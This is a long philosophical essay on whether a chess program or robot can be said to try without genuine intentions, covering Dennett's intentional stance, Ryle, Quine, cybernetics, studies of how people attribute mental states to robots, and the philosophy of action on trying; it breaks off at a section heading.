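# Instrumentalism about mental states, and whether a system can be said to try without having genuine intentions

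## Two questions in the claim that a machine is trying

People often describe machines as they describe one another, saying that a chess program wants to castle, thinks its king is safe, or is trying to win a piece. Philosophers disagree about what such statements commit a speaker to. Realists about mental states hold that beliefs and intentions exist whether or not anyone uses them to predict behaviour, so a statement about a program's intentions is true only if the program really has them. Instrumentalists hold that such statements are tools for prediction and are justified when they predict well, even if nothing inside the program corresponds to the word "intention". Much of this dispute concerns the account that the American philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Philosophers of action have also argued, mostly in a separate literature, over whether a person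 can try to do something without intending to do it. Both disputes bear on the claim that a machine is trying.

Suppose a knight stands between a chess program's rook and the opponent's queen. The program pushes a pawn to a square where the knight can take it. The knight takes the pawn, and the rook takes the queen. A spectator says the program tried to win the queen.

Anyone could read part of this claim off the record of the game. The word "tried" adds that the program pushed the pawn in order to capture the queen. A weaker program might make the same moves but lose the pawn by oversight and only then find the queen exposed. The spectator would be wrong to call that pawn move an attempt on the queen. An attempt also doesn't have to succeed. If the opponent had seen the trap and left the knight alone, the stronger program would still have tried to capture the queen.

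One question is whether trying, in this sense, requires an intention, the state of being set on doing something. Another is what having an intention consists in. The two are easy to confuse because a person who is trying to do something, such as catch a train, nearly always intends to do it.

A philosopher might hold that trying requires an intention and that an intention is an inner state. On this view, whether the spectator is right that the program is trying to win the queen depends on what is inside the program. Its moves are only evidence of that state. Two programs could play identical games even though only one was trying to win the queen, and to find out which, someone would have to examine their inner workings and know what to look for.

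Her colleague agrees that trying requires an intention, but thinks that having an intention is just behaving in a certain pattern. On this view, a program has the intention, whatever its code is like, if it baits the knight when the bait will work, stops when the queen moves away, and looks for another route when the opponent declines the pawn.

It also suffices for anyone who thinks that trying requires only goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that adjusts to obstacles so as to bring about a certain outcome. But here it suffices for a different reason. The program tries without intending anything, or at least without anyone having to settle whether it does, and the theory of intention drops out of the matter. So two people can agree that the program tried and disagree about whether it intended to win the queen. It also follows that a proof that machines have no intentions would not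 show that they never try, unless someone adds the premise that trying requires intending. (Whether it does is a question on which philosophers of action have been divided since the 1970s.)

### Intention and intentionality

"Intentionality" means the property of being about something, although it looks like the noun for having intentions. A belief that the king is safe is about the king, and a fear of losing is about a loss that may never happen. Intentions, desires, hopes and hunches also have this property. In the first footnote of his 1971 paper, Dennett explains that he capitalizes the word to distinguish it from the narrower notion of intentional action, which concerns what someone intends to do.

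He treats intentionality as a feature of language and offers a rough test for it. In most sentences, you can swap one name for another name of the same thing without making a true sentence false. If Anna sat opposite the stranger, and the stranger was her brother, then Anna sat opposite her brother. The swap fails with "wanted". Anna may have wanted to beat the stranger without wanting to beat her brother, if she did not know who he was. A second mark of intentionality is that the object need not exist, as when people looked for cities of gold.

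"Try" also passes this test. A burglar who tries to open a door does not thereby try to set off the alarm, even if opening the door is what sets it off. So even an account of trying that doesn't require intention still involves intentionality, because the outcome at which the behaviour aims has to come under one description and not another. Dennett draws the same conclusion about machines, writing that the goals of a goal-directed computer "must be specified Intentionally, just like desires".

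### What an intention might be

The word "intention" has several meanings, even when applied only to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. If the spectator's remark is about intention at all, it is about the second of these, the intention with which the program pushed the pawn.

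Most philosophers of action now explain all of these through a mental state of intending. Donald Davidson had tried to do without such a state, but he was moved by the case of someone who intends to write a book review and has not yet opened the book. The reviewer has not begun to act, so the intention can't be a feature of anything the reviewer is doing. If such a state exists before the action, it is natural to suppose that it persists during the action. Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, adds that the role of intentions in the plans people use to coordinate what they do makes them distinctive states that do not reduce to clusters of desires and beliefs. *Disjunctivism about Intending*, a recent paper that rejects this picture, still calls the view that intending is a plan-like state "overwhelmingly predominant".

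A minority of philosophers deny that intending is a state. Michael Thompson and others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it intentionally. They point out that "he is crossing the road" can be true of a man even if a car hits him as he steps off the kerb, so being on the way does not require getting far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection to this view. Suppose a man intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. He can no longer walk home by that route, so it is unclear in what sense he is on the way to doing so. Only his intention seems to connect his steps with that outcome.

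None of this settles the case of the chess program. On the minority view, the progress in question must be towards an *intentional* act, and whether a program can perform one is part of what is in dispute. A philosopher can accept the majority view, that intention is a mental state, and still hold that to be in that state is to behave, and to be ready to behave, in a certain pattern. The majority view therefore does not require intention to be something inside the agent.

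### Realism, eliminativism and instrumentalism

For centuries, astronomers calculated the positions of the planets using epicycles, small circles whose centres travel round larger ones. Nobody now has a stake in epicycles, so the possible attitudes to them are easy to tell apart. A realist thinks that Mars really moves on such a circle. An eliminativist thinks that epicycles don't exist and that astronomy should stop mentioning them. An instrumentalist uses them to predict where Mars will appear next month, and thinks the accuracy of the prediction is the only justification for using them. People have taken the same attitudes to electrons and other things that no one can see, but choosing an attitude is harder there because the theories are still in use.

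Realism about the mind is the view that beliefs and intentions exist whether or not anyone uses them to predict behaviour. Strong versions identify them with inner states that cause behaviour, while weaker versions might require only a real tendency in how a person acts. Eliminativism is the view that there are no such states and that a serious account of behaviour should not use the words "belief" and "intention". An eliminativist who also thinks that trying requires an intention has to conclude that nobody has ever tried to do anything, so this position does not support the common view that people try and machines only seem to.

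Instrumentalism treats people and machines alike. If predictive success justifies saying that a friend intends to catch the 8.15, the same sort of success justifies saying that a chess program intends to win the queen. Many readers find this account easy to accept for the program but very hard to accept for the friend, and much of the later debate comes from that discomfort. Instrumentalists also need to explain whether an attribution's usefulness makes it true.

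### The debate before 1971

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued against the assumption that words for mental states name hidden events. He held that to explain an act by its motive is to treat it as an instance of a tendency. When a stone breaks a pane of glass, the glass's brittleness is part of the explanation, but it isn't a second event that happened just before the stone hit. Similarly, a man passes his neighbour the salt out of politeness, and hearing the neighbour ask prompts him to do it at that moment. On this model, "the program is after the queen" describes how the program would play across many positions, and the opponent's last move triggered this particular pawn push.

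Ryle did not count every regular performance as the exercise of a motive. Someone acting from sheer habit does the same thing in the same circumstances whether or not he attends to it, and makes no effort to correct it, whereas someone acting from a motive acts with some care and purpose. Ryle insisted that this care lies in how the person acts, with no extra act of planning behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reconstructs his argument for this as a regress. If every intelligent act needed an earlier act of thinking to make it intelligent, that act of thinking, which can itself be done well or stupidly, would need another before it.

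This seems clearly to support the view that intention is a pattern in behaviour. It helps less with trying, because Ryle uses the word without analysing it. To ascribe a motive to a person, he writes, is to describe what he "tends to try to do or bring about". His remarks on grammar are relevant, though. Ullin Place, in *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999), describes how Ryle sorted psychological verbs. Activity verbs take the continuous form (Jane is swimming), disposition verbs take only the habitual form, and achievement verbs report something that happens at an instant. By that test "win the queen" is an achievement and "try" is an activity, since a program can be trying to win the queen for six moves. "Intend" fits better with the dispositions. That would explain why "it tried" and "it intended to" sound like different claims, though grammar can't show that the activity ever occurs without the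 disposition.

Scholars disagree about how far Ryle was a behaviourist. On the usual reading, he wanted to translate every statement about a mind into statements about what the person would do in given circumstances. Such translations fail because the list of circumstances is endless and the exceptions have to be stated in terms of further mental states. Place accepts that Ryle was a behaviourist of a kind, and counts Ryle's analysis of dispositions into if-then statements among his achievements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Ryle rejects the usual reading and emphasises his comparison of a dispositional statement to a ticket that licenses inferences. "John knows French" entitles a hearer to expect that John will follow what he reads in *Le Monde*, unless, say, he is drunk or panicking. This view is close to instrumentalism in valuing the statement for what it lets people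 predict, but Ryle never suggested that John does not really know French.

The American logician W. V. Quine had a more radical doubt. In *Replies*, he restated his thesis that two translators could disagree about what a sentence means and still agree about everything that speakers of both languages are disposed to say. Quine thought that if the speakers' behaviour could not settle which translator was right, no further fact could. The doubt extends to belief, because the obvious way to learn a stranger's beliefs is to ask and then translate the answer. According to *The intentionality of observation* (1973), Quine held that even all possible evidence would not determine whether two people believed or wanted the same thing.

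A related worry was that defining beliefs and desires by behaviour is circular. Dennett gives the example of a man standing under a tree. This shows that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry, and that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. One can ask him, but his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. Similarly, in the chess case, the pawn move is evidence that the program wants the queen only if the program in some sense expects the knight to take the pawn. So no single belief or desire can be defined by behaviour alone.

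Quine thought that talk of belief, though not meaningless, does not merit a place in an objective account of the world, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*. Dennett says the psychologist B. F. Skinner kept such terms out of his science for another reason: they fit any data too easily, like the explanation by Molière's doctor that a sleeping powder works by its power to bring sleep. Excluding these terms is close to eliminativism as a policy for science, but not as a view of everyday speech, at least for Quine, who expected people to go on talking about beliefs.

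By then Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) had given a very different account of purpose, one that needs neither beliefs nor intentions. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed classifying the behaviour of animals and machines by the same outward criteria. It grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's war work on a device to forecast the position of enemy aircraft, as Andrew Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The paper defines behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A clock fails this test, even though a clockmaker built it for a purpose, because its movement does not tend towards a final condition. A gun also fails, since anyone can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism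 passes because signals from the target correct its course whenever it strays. The paper calls this control by the margin of error negative feedback.

A light-seeking machine that overcorrects will swing in wider and wider arcs until it misses its target. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, who do much the same when they carry a glass of water to their lips. It suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. For anyone who thinks that trying requires only goal-directed behaviour, feedback is the obvious model. A target-seeking torpedo acts towards an outcome that it may or may not reach, and nobody has to ask whether it intends anything.

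Still, the definition rests on the words "may be interpreted", which made Rosenblueth and colleagues uneasy. They conceded that the definition was vague, then appealed to human voluntary action, where they considered purpose "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. The paper therefore contains both an interpreter-dependent and a realist notion of purpose.

Feedback also leaves a system's goal less definite than it first appears. A torpedo that steers by the sound of propellers will follow a noisy decoy as readily as a ship. While the noise comes from a ship, the torpedo's course corrections fit either the ship or the noise as its goal. Once the torpedo follows a decoy, they favour the noise, although the navy intended it to hit ships. Likewise, a program that wins the queen may have been trying to win the queen, or only to do whatever brought checkmate nearer.

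Nothing in the torpedo corresponds to being wrong about an opponent. Rosenblueth and colleagues did allow for prediction, as when a cat runs to where the mouse will be, but the cat extrapolates only a path. The chess program offers its pawn expecting another player, who has her own view of the board, to take it. If she declines, a spectator who wants to say what the program was doing has to mention what it had information about and what it got wrong, as well as its goal. In 1971, Dennett proposed attributing goals and information together, wherever doing so predicts what a system will do.

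## Dennett's proposal: attribute beliefs and desires where doing so predicts

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He adds that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone who wants to predict it. His main example is a person playing against a chess computer who wants to know its next move.

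### Three ways to predict a chess computer

If the opponent of a chess-playing computer knows its design, including its program, she can work through the instructions to predict its reply to her move. Dennett calls this the design stance, and it depends on the idea of a function. A radio engineer with a wiring diagram predicts what a circuit will do by assuming that each resistor and transistor performs its function, without knowing what they are made of. The opponent can divide the computer finely, into transistors and switches, or more coarsely, into components that generate strategies and test their consequences. Either way, she assumes that nothing has broken. If a switch has burnt out, which she can't learn from the design, her prediction may be wrong.

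She could instead take the physical stance and work from the computer's actual physical state and the laws of nature. Dennett thinks she could in principle work out its reply in the chess game this way, by tracing the energy of her input through the machine until the reply was printed. In practice there are far too many variables. People take the physical stance towards computers mainly to predict malfunctions with an obvious cause, such as a flood or an unplugged cable.

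By 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could still predict a computer's move from the intentional stance, by working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. This assumes that the computer will work as its designers meant it to, and that they designed it well enough to find the best move. The opponent asks what the most rational thing for the computer to do is, given certain goals, constraints and information. In chess the goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, in some order of importance, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information can include misinformation, and it can also be about the opponent. Dennett says his own prediction might depend on whether he thinks the computer has information about his inability to see four moves ahead.

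Predictions of this kind can go wrong in more ways than the others. The opponent may be wrong about the computer's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or she may be worse than the computer at finding the best move. A weakness in the design may also make the computer play badly, which she can't foresee by thinking about good moves. Dennett calls these predictions "very precarious". They came true often enough to be useful, which he credits to the programmers of the day.

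Predictions based on a chess computer's beliefs and desires are useful even when they don't single out one move. As Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* (1981), a typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit. An opponent who can't predict the computer's exact move can still rule out nearly all the alternatives.

### Why the predictor has to assume rationality

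Suppose a mouse sees a cat waiting at a mousehole to its left and cheese at another to its right. Nearly everyone would predict that the mouse will go right. As Dennett reconstructs the reasoning, the mouse believes the cat is on the left and the cheese is on the right because it can see them, and it wants to eat the cheese and avoid the cat.

But a mouse with these beliefs and desires could still walk straight up to the cat. To predict that it won't, we must also assume that it connects them. If it believes that there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, it has to conclude that it had better not go left. This step is modus ponens, though Dennett doesn't suppose that the mouse recites logic to itself. We can credit it with the conditional belief and a general rule of inference, or just with a rule that takes it directly from "cat on the left" to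 keeping right, and we will predict the same behaviour. Dennett argues that unless we assume that a system draws conclusions from its beliefs and acts on them, we can't rule out its doing something "utterly stupid", and then attributing beliefs and desires to it has no predictive power.

The assumption of rationality is only a starting point. When a person does something unexpected, we usually suspect first that he lacked some information (he didn't hear, or he doesn't know English) or that we misjudged his priorities. We doubt his rationality only later. Each exception we then make for him complicates the next prediction, and after enough exceptions we do better to drop the assumption and switch to the design stance. Whether people are rational enough for the assumption to work became a main point of dispute in the 1980s.

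Dennett also uses the assumption of rationality to escape the circle about the man under the tree, whose behaviour is evidence of a belief only if we assume a desire, and evidence of the desire only if we assume a belief. The circle remains in any single case, but over many cases people's beliefs and desires must be mostly the ones they ought to have in their circumstances, which gives the interpreter a place to begin. Dennett later turned this idea into rules. The interpreter attributes to a system the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available, along with basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and desires for the means to them. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a falsehood because he correctly remembers that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever.

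Dennett expects the computer to have the beliefs it ought to have because programmers designed it to play well, and he expects the same of animals because of natural selection. He imagines explorers who land on a distant planet and find creatures unlike any on Earth. If the creatures have evolved, the explorers can work out what is good and bad for them in that environment and which information would help them, and from that infer what they probably want and believe. Dennett grants that this is a sort of anthropomorphizing but thinks it is innocent, because the explorers assume only that the creatures perceive, act and are rational.

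The intentional stance yields predictions of actions, which may involve very different movements. Dennett makes this point against Skinner, who tried to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs. Imagine that someone has trained a mouse to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would stop after four steps and jab its nose into the air. Dennett expects it to take a fifth step. Skinner could reply that the mouse had learned to produce an effect, the bar going down. So Dennett imagines a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. Shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, the man will presumably press the button under the one that *looks* longer. To predict this, we need to know what he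 takes to be the case as well as which effect he is after. (Dennett offers both as thought experiments and reports no trials.)

### A knight in the corner

Dennett does not analyse trying in *Intentional Systems*. His closest remark in *True Believers* is that even the cleverest engineers may find it practically impossible to keep a remote-controlled space probe clearly in mind without viewing it as "trying and avoiding, wanting and believing". The example that follows is therefore an application of his account, using his scheme of goals, constraints and information.

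An enemy knight has just captured the program's rook in a corner. The knight can move to only two squares from there. The program's king guards one and a pawn guards the other, so the knight can't leave safely, but nothing is attacking it yet. The program's bishop could attack it from the square diagonally next to the corner, but another of the program's pawns is standing there. The queens are off the board, and nothing urgent is happening elsewhere.

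The program's goal is to win pieces while giving up little in return, as a means to checkmate. Its constraints are the rules of chess. Its information is the position of every piece, and it can look a few moves ahead. The prediction also assumes that the program will do whatever best serves its goal. Winning the knight would serve that goal, but the program has to attack the knight before the opponent can open an escape route. The quickest way is with the bishop, which needs the pawn's square. So the program should push the pawn, bring up the bishop and then take the knight. An opponent who reasons like this can predict that the pawn will move, but not whether it will go forward one square or two, because either clears the way.

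If trying is acting towards an outcome, whether or not it is reached, then on this account the program is trying to trap the knight. The pawn move is what we would expect from a program that has the goal of capturing the knight and acts rationally on its information. The opponent didn't need to look at the code or wait to see whether the program would win the knight.

But the pawn move alone is weak evidence, because a program that only wanted its bishop on a more open diagonal would push the same pawn and then move the bishop to the same square. To tell the two programs apart, the opponent has to interfere. Suppose that, after the pawn move, she places her own bishop where it protects the escape square next to the program's king. The king can't capture a protected piece, so the knight will escape there if the program goes ahead and brings up its bishop. A program that is after the knight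 should first block the line between the enemy bishop and the escape square by advancing a third pawn one square, to where a neighbouring pawn protects it. A program that only wanted a better diagonal for its bishop has no reason to block the line first.

If the program could not close the line with a pawn or keep the knight in some other way, it should give up on the knight and make other moves that help it towards checkmate. If it kept moving pieces towards the corner to trap a knight that could easily escape, that would count against the attribution, or at least against the program's rationality.

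A third possibility is that the program may have overlooked the enemy bishop's line to the escape square. In that case the same goal, combined with misinformation, leads it to bring up its own bishop anyway, and the opponent can say that it was still trying to trap the knight. This is a legitimate explanation, and she can test it by looking for other positions in which the program misses the same kind of thing. But she could rescue any attribution by inventing a new gap in the program's information after every surprise. An attribution that needs constant rescue doesn't help her predict the next move, which was the reason for making it.

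This derivation doesn't require an intention in addition to the goal. Dennett allows us to attribute intentions, along with hopes, fears and hunches, but the question he tells the predictor to ask is only about goals, constraints and information. Someone who agrees with Bratman that intentions don't reduce to desires and beliefs could accept every prediction about the knight and still deny that the program intended to trap it.

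### Whether the computer really has beliefs

After describing the intentional stance, Dennett says it is a "small step" to call the chess computer's information its beliefs and its goals its desires, because having information is already much like having a belief. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English might be said to possess the information in it. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, because it has to use that information to choose a move.

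Dennett's definition of an intentional system requires only that people can explain and predict the system's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it. He therefore calls doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs misplaced. Anyone who dislikes the word "beliefs" may use "belief-analogues", "information complexes" or "Intentional whatnots" instead and still make the same predictions. In the example, an opponent who credits the program with an information store and a goal specification will predict the same pawn move as one who says that it believes the knight is stuck and wants to capture it.

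Dennett says the decision to take the intentional stance is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". Someone playing against a chess computer can refuse to take it and accept losing. The same person can change stances without contradiction, using the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett doesn't claim that we regard the computer in the same way as a creature we consider conscious. He says a machine that can only play chess has a "pinched and artificial" rationality.

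He also denies that such predictions tell us how a system works. If someone asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, he would bet that more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would probably win, but he would have learned nothing about their brains. Dennett says that whoever explains behaviour by beliefs and desires takes out "a loan of intelligence". A psychologist must eventually repay it by showing how unintelligent parts can produce the behaviour. Likewise, if the chess program closes the line as predicted, its opponent still doesn't know how it searches for moves.

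This is a good answer to anyone who thinks it's a mistake to talk about the computer's beliefs, because they have to show what goes wrong when we do. It is less satisfying to someone who asks whether "the program believes the knight is stuck" is true. Dennett set that question aside in 1971 and answered it ten years later.

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, for a system to really believe something is for the most predictive interpretation of it to include that belief. This is a version of interpretivism, the theory that to have a belief or desire is to be well interpreted as having it. Dennett thinks we are free to take the stance or not, but he says that whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter. The behaviour has to be predictable "reliably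 and voluminously", but even thermostats seem to qualify as very modest believers, and critics were quick to object.

On Dennett's 1971 account, someone could say the chess program was trying to trap the knight without saying whether it really wanted the knight. By his 1981 standard, if attributing that desire is part of the best overall way of predicting the program, then the program really has the desire, and there is nothing more to find out about whether it does.

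### Centres of gravity

To explain how beliefs can be real without being items in the head, Dennett's *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (1981) compares them to centres of gravity. There are right and wrong answers about where an object's centre of gravity is, even though nobody expects to find it by breaking the object open. A plate slid over the edge of a table tips once its centre of gravity has passed the edge, and a ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle.

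Dennett takes the distinction between illata and abstracta from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. Illata are concrete things that a theory posits, such as particles too small to see. Abstracta are things that we define in order to calculate, such as a centre of gravity. Dennett classes beliefs and desires as abstracta. He had earlier called them "idealized fictions", which sounds more dismissive, and in 1991 he returned to the question of how real a centre of gravity is.

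The distinction also divides up the work of psychology. As Hoffman explains in *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennett's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (2003), Dennett wants to get from everyday talk of beliefs to the physiology of the brain in two stages. The first replaces everyday psychology with intentional system theory, an abstract account of what rational systems do. The second connects this theory with what he calls sub-personal cognitive psychology, which studies the internal mechanisms. Beliefs belong to the first stage. A scientist at the second stage may find inner representations, which would be illata, but they need not match the beliefs one by one.

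Lecture notes from Lancaster University describe three characters who behave alike. Mary is a person. Ruth is a robot whose designers copied the organisation of Mary's brain in silicon. Sally is a robot that runs a completely different program, which produces the same behaviour from the same inputs. If attributing beliefs to Mary predicts her behaviour, attributing the same beliefs to Ruth and Sally predicts theirs. But even if each belief corresponds to something inside Mary and Ruth, it need not correspond to anything inside Sally. These internal differences still matter when something breaks, just as a cassette and a compact disc of the same concerto sound much alike until they are damaged, and then go wrong in different ways.

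If beliefs and desires are abstracta, then the two programs that play identical games are either both trying to win the queen or both not trying, whereas a strong realist says that only one is. But a centre of gravity doesn't push the plate off the table, and a strong realist thinks that a desire for the queen does help to push the pawn. She can fairly complain that Dennett's account keeps the predictions but leaves out the causal role of desires.

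The language of thought hypothesis holds that the brain contains something like sentences that match our beliefs. In 1981 Dennett thought some version of it was likely to prove correct, because nobody had imagined a plausible alternative in any detail. But he insisted that it was separate from another empirical claim, that there is a real pattern in people's behaviour. He thought we could be sure of that claim whatever neuroscientists discovered.

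### The Martians who predict by physics

Robert Nozick objected to Dennett by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They don't need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. It then seems that we have beliefs only relative to observers who can't predict us without attributing beliefs to us.

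Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something objective. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they could predict exactly how his fingers would move as he dialed and his vocal cords would vibrate as he spoke. But he or someone else could have placed the same order with indefinitely many other movements, and the effect on the market would have been almost the same. If the Martians didn't see this, they would miss a real pattern, however accurate their predictions.

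He makes the point again with a prediction contest between a human and a Martian, who both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because the human knew nothing about these interactions.

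Dennett notices a flaw in his own story that he finds instructive. A Martian who competes against a human is already treating her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win. He concludes that beings who observe, theorise and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. They might therefore fail to notice that we are believers, but they must have the concept of a believer.

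The Martians could likewise predict the chess program's pawn move, which closes the line, by calculating every voltage. They would not learn from this that the program would also have closed the line against a bishop on another square, or that a program running on quite different hardware would have done the same. The kind of pattern they would miss is less clear, because a realist about inner states can agree that the pattern exists and explain it by a type of inner state that different physical materials can realise. The example shows that physics leaves out a useful generalisation about believers, but not that being a believer consists in fitting it.

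### What studies of robots measure

Psychologists and roboticists have studied whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that their methods measure whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot but neglect the other half of the stance, which is expecting the robot to act rationally on them.

His example is a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light has come on. Two observers agree that it believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. One expects it to do whatever is most rational given those states. The other uses the rule that if the robot wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Both predict that it will head for the kitchen. But the second observer might also think that under certain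 conditions the robot slows down, or makes a complete turn and stops. The two would then disagree about what it will do next while attributing the same beliefs and desires to it. Datteri suggests that this second way of predicting is a kind of "mentalistic design stance", which Dennett doesn't explicitly discuss.

A researcher can also predict a system's behaviour without attributing any desire to it. In what the psychologist John Anderson called rational analysis, the researcher specifies the system's goal and environment and predicts that it will behave optimally. Someone could treat a robot this way too.

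Dennett allowed in 1971 for cases like Datteri's second observer, who seems to be a counterexample to his claim that beliefs and desires predict nothing unless we assume rationality. He said that a predictor might replace this general assumption with separate rules for separate subjects, but warned that this becomes cumbersome. For example, if somebody leaves a bin in front of the vacuum cleaner's docking station, an observer who relies on the rule about turning towards the kitchen can't tell what the robot will do, whereas one who assumes rationality will expect it to look for a way round. Datteri fairly objects that Dennett never defines rationality, so two people who both assume it may expect the robot to take different routes.

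In 2019, Marchesi and colleagues published Instance, the questionnaire that Datteri considers perhaps the most advanced. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub, and participants move a slider between two descriptions of each scenario. One scenario is about trying. iCub is playing cards with a man, and when he looks away, iCub leans over and then returns to its place. The two descriptions are "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The researchers score the first as mentalistic.

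Someone who chooses this caption may really believe that the robot wanted to cheat, or may just find it a handy way to describe the pictures. Datteri thinks this ambiguity rarely matters for the research. He is more concerned that the answer doesn't show how the participant connects the robot's supposed desire with its behaviour. A person who takes the attempt to cheat seriously should expect iCub to lean over again the next time the man looks away, and to sit still while he is watching, but a participant can choose the caption without expecting either. Other researchers told participants that a human or an algorithm was controlling the robot and then compared their reactions, without checking whether the instruction had changed how participants thought about the robot. Datteri bases his criticism on the design of these studies and offers no new data on how people would answer if asked about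 rationality.

Datteri points to a 1995 experiment with infants by Gergely and colleagues as a possible model. Two groups of twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball travel along a curved path to a certain place. For one group, an obstacle stood in the way and the ball went round it. For the other, the obstacle stood behind the ball, so the detour served no purpose. The researchers then took the obstacle out of the way. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball followed the familiar curve than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected it to take the shortest available path to its goal. Datteri admits that this notion of rationality is narrow and leaves open whether researchers can adapt the task to robots. A similar test for the chess program would take spectators who say it is trying to trap the knight and ask them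 what they expect it to do once the enemy bishop protects the escape square.

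## Does trying require intending? The philosophy of action since the 1970s

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A baby who wants a rattle can't say so, but she reaches for it, and if her father moves it to her other side she reaches that way instead. Anscombe thought that only creatures with sensation can try to get things, and that they must know, or at least think, that the thing is there.

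Bratman observes that the same seems even more clearly true of intention. Straining at the lid of a jar is an excellent sign that someone intends to open it. But a sign can occur without the thing it normally indicates, as a cough can occur without a cold. So Anscombe's remark doesn't settle whether someone could try to open a jar without intending to.

The most demanding view is that trying to do something requires intending to do it. A chess program would then be trying to win the queen only if it intended to. A weaker view is that trying requires some intention, but perhaps a different one, such as an intention to give a promising line of play a chance. The least demanding view is that trying requires no intention, only behaviour that the agent guides towards the outcome.

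### Trying when success is easy

People seldom say that someone tried to sit down unless something went wrong. Wittgenstein remarked that when he raised his arm, he did not usually *try* to raise it. If he was right, trying happens only where there is difficulty or doubt, and a chess program that easily captures the queen hasn't tried to capture it. Brian O'Shaughnessy argued instead that every intentional action involves trying, first in a 1973 paper and then in *The Will* (1980), as did Jennifer Hornsby in *Actions* (1980).

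Their best-known example is a patient who has no feeling in one arm. A doctor tells him to close his eyes and raise it, but holds it still. The patient thinks his arm has gone up and is surprised to see that it hasn't moved. He didn't raise his arm, but he certainly tried to. If the doctor had let go and the arm had risen, the patient would have gone about it in exactly the same way. It is hard to believe that he would have tried only if the doctor was holding his arm, so he would have tried in this case too, and succeeded. The same should then be true of anyone who raises an arm in the ordinary way.

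O'Shaughnessy also thought that an onlooker could always have some reason to doubt that an action would succeed. If she wrongly believes that a man's arm is paralysed, she can say "he's trying to raise it" before it goes up. What she says still seems true, and her mistake can't be what makes him try. *Are you trying?* quotes O'Shaughnessy's claim that this ever-present possibility of failure "gives trying a permanent foothold in intentional action". The argument also needs the premise that whether a man is trying doesn't depend on what anyone doubts. The possibility of failure isn't enough by itself, since digestion can also fail and nobody tries to digest.

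In lectures in 1967, Paul Grice explained why "tried" sounds odd when success was easy. If a speaker says only that Anna tried to sit down, her hearers wonder why she didn't say that Anna sat down, which is shorter and tells them more. They conclude that Anna failed or had some difficulty. They infer this from the speaker's choice of words, not from what the words mean. The speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding that Anna managed it at once.

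Some philosophers reply that the doubt is part of the meaning. "Anna is trying to sit down, though nothing is stopping her and nobody thinks that anything might" sounds incoherent, not just long-winded. But Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, give a good reason to side with Grice. Someone who knows she can raise her arm usually knows that if she tried to raise it, she would succeed. It would be strange if knowing this prevented her from trying. They allow that "try" sometimes means something like "try hard", as when a tennis player says he can beat an opponent without even trying.

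It doesn't follow that people try to do everything they do intentionally. Bratman imagines running a marathon in shoes that are a family heirloom. He knows the race will wear them down and notices it happening as he runs. He thinks he wears them down intentionally, but he doesn't look for ways to wear them down or check whether he is succeeding, and it would be odd to say that he was trying to. At most, someone who acts intentionally is trying to do *something*. And the patient with the numb arm intends to raise it, so we can't tell from his case whether anyone ever tries without intending.

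### Bratman's two video games

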